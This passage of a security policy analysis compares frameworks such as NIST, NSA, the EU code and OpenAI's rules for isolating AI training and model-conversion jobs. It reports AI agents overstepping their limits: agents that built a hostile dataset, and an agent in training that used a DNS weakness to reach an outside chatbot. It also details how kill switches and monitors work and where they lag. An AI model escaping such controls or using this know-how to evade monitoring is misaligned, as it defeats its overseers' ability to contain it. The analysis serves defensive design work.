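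AI agents also make the levels harder to apply. An attacker with a level 1 budget may now be able to use agents to try much of what RAND expected from a level 3 group, though trying more attacks doesn't give them the stolen passwords or inside contacts that a syndicate has.

The EU code also focuses on theft. Its security measures include a register of every stored copy of the weights, strong encryption, and a review at least every six months of who and what can access the weights. Signatories don't have to apply these measures to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. That exemption makes sense for theft, but not for hostile files, which can take over a machine however capable the company's own model is.

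AI companies have also long prioritized protecting model weights. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* calls unreleased weights "paramount to protect" because they are core intellectual property. Anthropic's limits on outgoing bandwidth also mainly protect weights.

The NSA guidance deals most directly with files from strangers. It advises organizations to inspect an imported model in a separate, secure zone before running it on their main systems, using a scanner if a suitable one exists. This is close to putting the converter in its own sandbox, but the guidance doesn't specify what the zone may reach or which credentials it may hold. Operators therefore still have to set those limits, and they can't rely on scanning alone, because the ShadowPickle tests showed that a careful attacker can get past some scanners completely.

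The NSA and its partners added guidance on AI data in May 2025, recommending hashes and digital signatures to detect tampering. These would reveal changes made to a dataset after its release, but they would not have stopped the July agents, who had created the hostile dataset themselves.

NIST may eventually produce something more specific. It is writing sets of controls that adapt its catalogue to AI, and NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists components to protect that include training data and configuration settings as well as weights. Configuration settings are a welcome addition, given how many of the 2026 flaws were in the code that reads them. NIST plans sets for five uses:

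- adapting and using generative AI
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- developing AI systems

None of these control sets is mainly about loading or converting models from strangers, though the ones for fine-tuning and for developers could cover this. For developers, NIST (2025) proposes matching the catalogue's controls to its existing guidance on secure software and on the misuse of powerful models. According to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the new sets should also complement NIST's draft cybersecurity profile for AI.

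Progress has been slow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and a discussion outline of the predictive AI set in January 2026, when it was still asking readers which controls to add (NIST, 2026). The main change to the project's page since then is a new name, because an executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". A designer who needs a standard now should use the general catalogue.

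OpenAI's August 2026 rules are closer to what a model-processing service needs. They require stronger sandboxes for any research job that runs "model-generated or otherwise untrusted code", and for software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. A program that opens a pickle file from an unknown source fits the first description. OpenAI also wants its network controls to keep working if one job or supporting service fails, so that a single break-in doesn't open a route to the internet, as happened with its package proxy in July.

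OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, services that host models, businesses that deploy them and users to secure the systems they control. This requirement would cover many services that the AI Act and the Accord leave out. It would also spread the cost well beyond OpenAI. However, a duty to "secure" a system is no more precise than the existing texts.

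### How quickly does OpenAI stop a job?

OpenAI gives more figures for response times than the official texts do. It announced in October that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, includes this restriction in a wider policy.

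OpenAI's policy combines three barriers, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates the job from the host computer, and network and cloud rules cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out. If monitoring software detects that a model has reached the internet, the software pages security staff and stops the job automatically.

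Staff can also stop a job through a central system, which halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The delay occurs because the computers that run the model briefly store the job's permission to continue, which in effect makes it a credential that expires after 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If the central system fails, the models' output stops too, so they can't keep running while staff are unable to stop them through it.

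On its busiest day, the July intruder averaged about three actions every 35 seconds. That is few, but the 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the job. Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm and should pause the job if they can't, so the pause could come about an hour after detection.

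Stopping the job took longer on September 20, when an agent in training used a DNS weakness to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the job kept running for another two and a half hours. If this alert was in the most serious category, staff greatly exceeded the 30-minute limit. An instant off switch would have saved at most 35 seconds. The automatic stop in the November policy should help much more, because it doesn't wait for a person to decide.

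A conversion service can't simply copy this system. OpenAI's switch covers research jobs that run a model, including some that process data, and it works by cutting off the model's output. Malicious code in a pickle file can run without a model, so to stop it the platform has to destroy the virtual machine and cancel any credentials the job holds.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring also uses about 20% as much computation as the model activity being monitored, and admits that its new security rules have caused great cost and delays to research. A converter with no network card leaves its operator much less to monitor, so ordinary process records and a time limit are probably enough.

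OpenAI relaxes the isolation once employees start using a model for their everyday work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, and OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on monitoring. The offline rule therefore covers research jobs, but not everything OpenAI does with an unreleased model.

### Who checks?

NIST has the most developed method for checking compliance. A companion guide, Special Publication 800-53A, lists what assessors should look for under each control. They can read documents, interview staff or test the system. Testing gives the best evidence: if a written policy forbids a fetcher from opening other customers' folders, assessors can have the fetcher try to open one and see whether the system blocks it.

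| Text | Who has to follow it | How somebody can check |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's catalogue | US agencies and many of their suppliers | NIST's assessment guide |
| NSA guidance | Nobody | No official test |
| AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | The Commission can demand information and evaluate the model |
| RAND's levels | Nobody | Hired attackers can try to steal the weights |
| OpenAI's rules | OpenAI, by its own choice | Mainly OpenAI's own tests |
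| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | An external auditor, with no deadline for finishing |

Two people who work in auditing have criticized the Accord for relying on auditors without setting rules for them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect both the public and careful auditors, who now compete with firms that do poor work for less. Both writers' firms would probably gain from stricter rules, but the writers are right that an audit means little if the company writes the standard and chooses the auditor.

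OpenAI proposes that developers write a safety case, a structured and evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable, before they continue a major training run. Aviation and other industries already use safety cases, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes a full safety case as an aspiration and offers only initial guidelines. A conversion service is far simpler than a frontier training run, so its operator could write a convincing safety case much sooner.

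### Numbers the designer has to choose

NIST deliberately leaves many values in its catalogue blank. The catalogue has to serve both payroll offices and weapons laboratories, and a token lifetime or review interval that suits one would not suit the other. Companies may also keep treating a fixed number as the target long after it is no longer adequate. But when the value is blank, a careless operator can choose one year, document it and pass the assessment.

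For the example conversion service, an operator could fill the main gaps like this:

| Control | What the official texts leave open | Value for the example | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | How long a job's token lasts | 15 minutes | A copied token fails after 20 minutes |
| Network | Which exceptions to allow | None for the converter | A test program inside it can't make any connection |
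| Sandbox | How strong the isolation must be | One virtual machine per job | A job can't see another job's files or processes |
| Disposal | How often to destroy a worker | After every job | A harmless file left by one job is missing from the next |
| Correlation | Which events to join, and how fast | An alarm within 15 minutes | A planted sequence across two jobs pages an engineer at night |

An outside auditor could run all five tests without access to customers' models, and should also read the permissions of each role.
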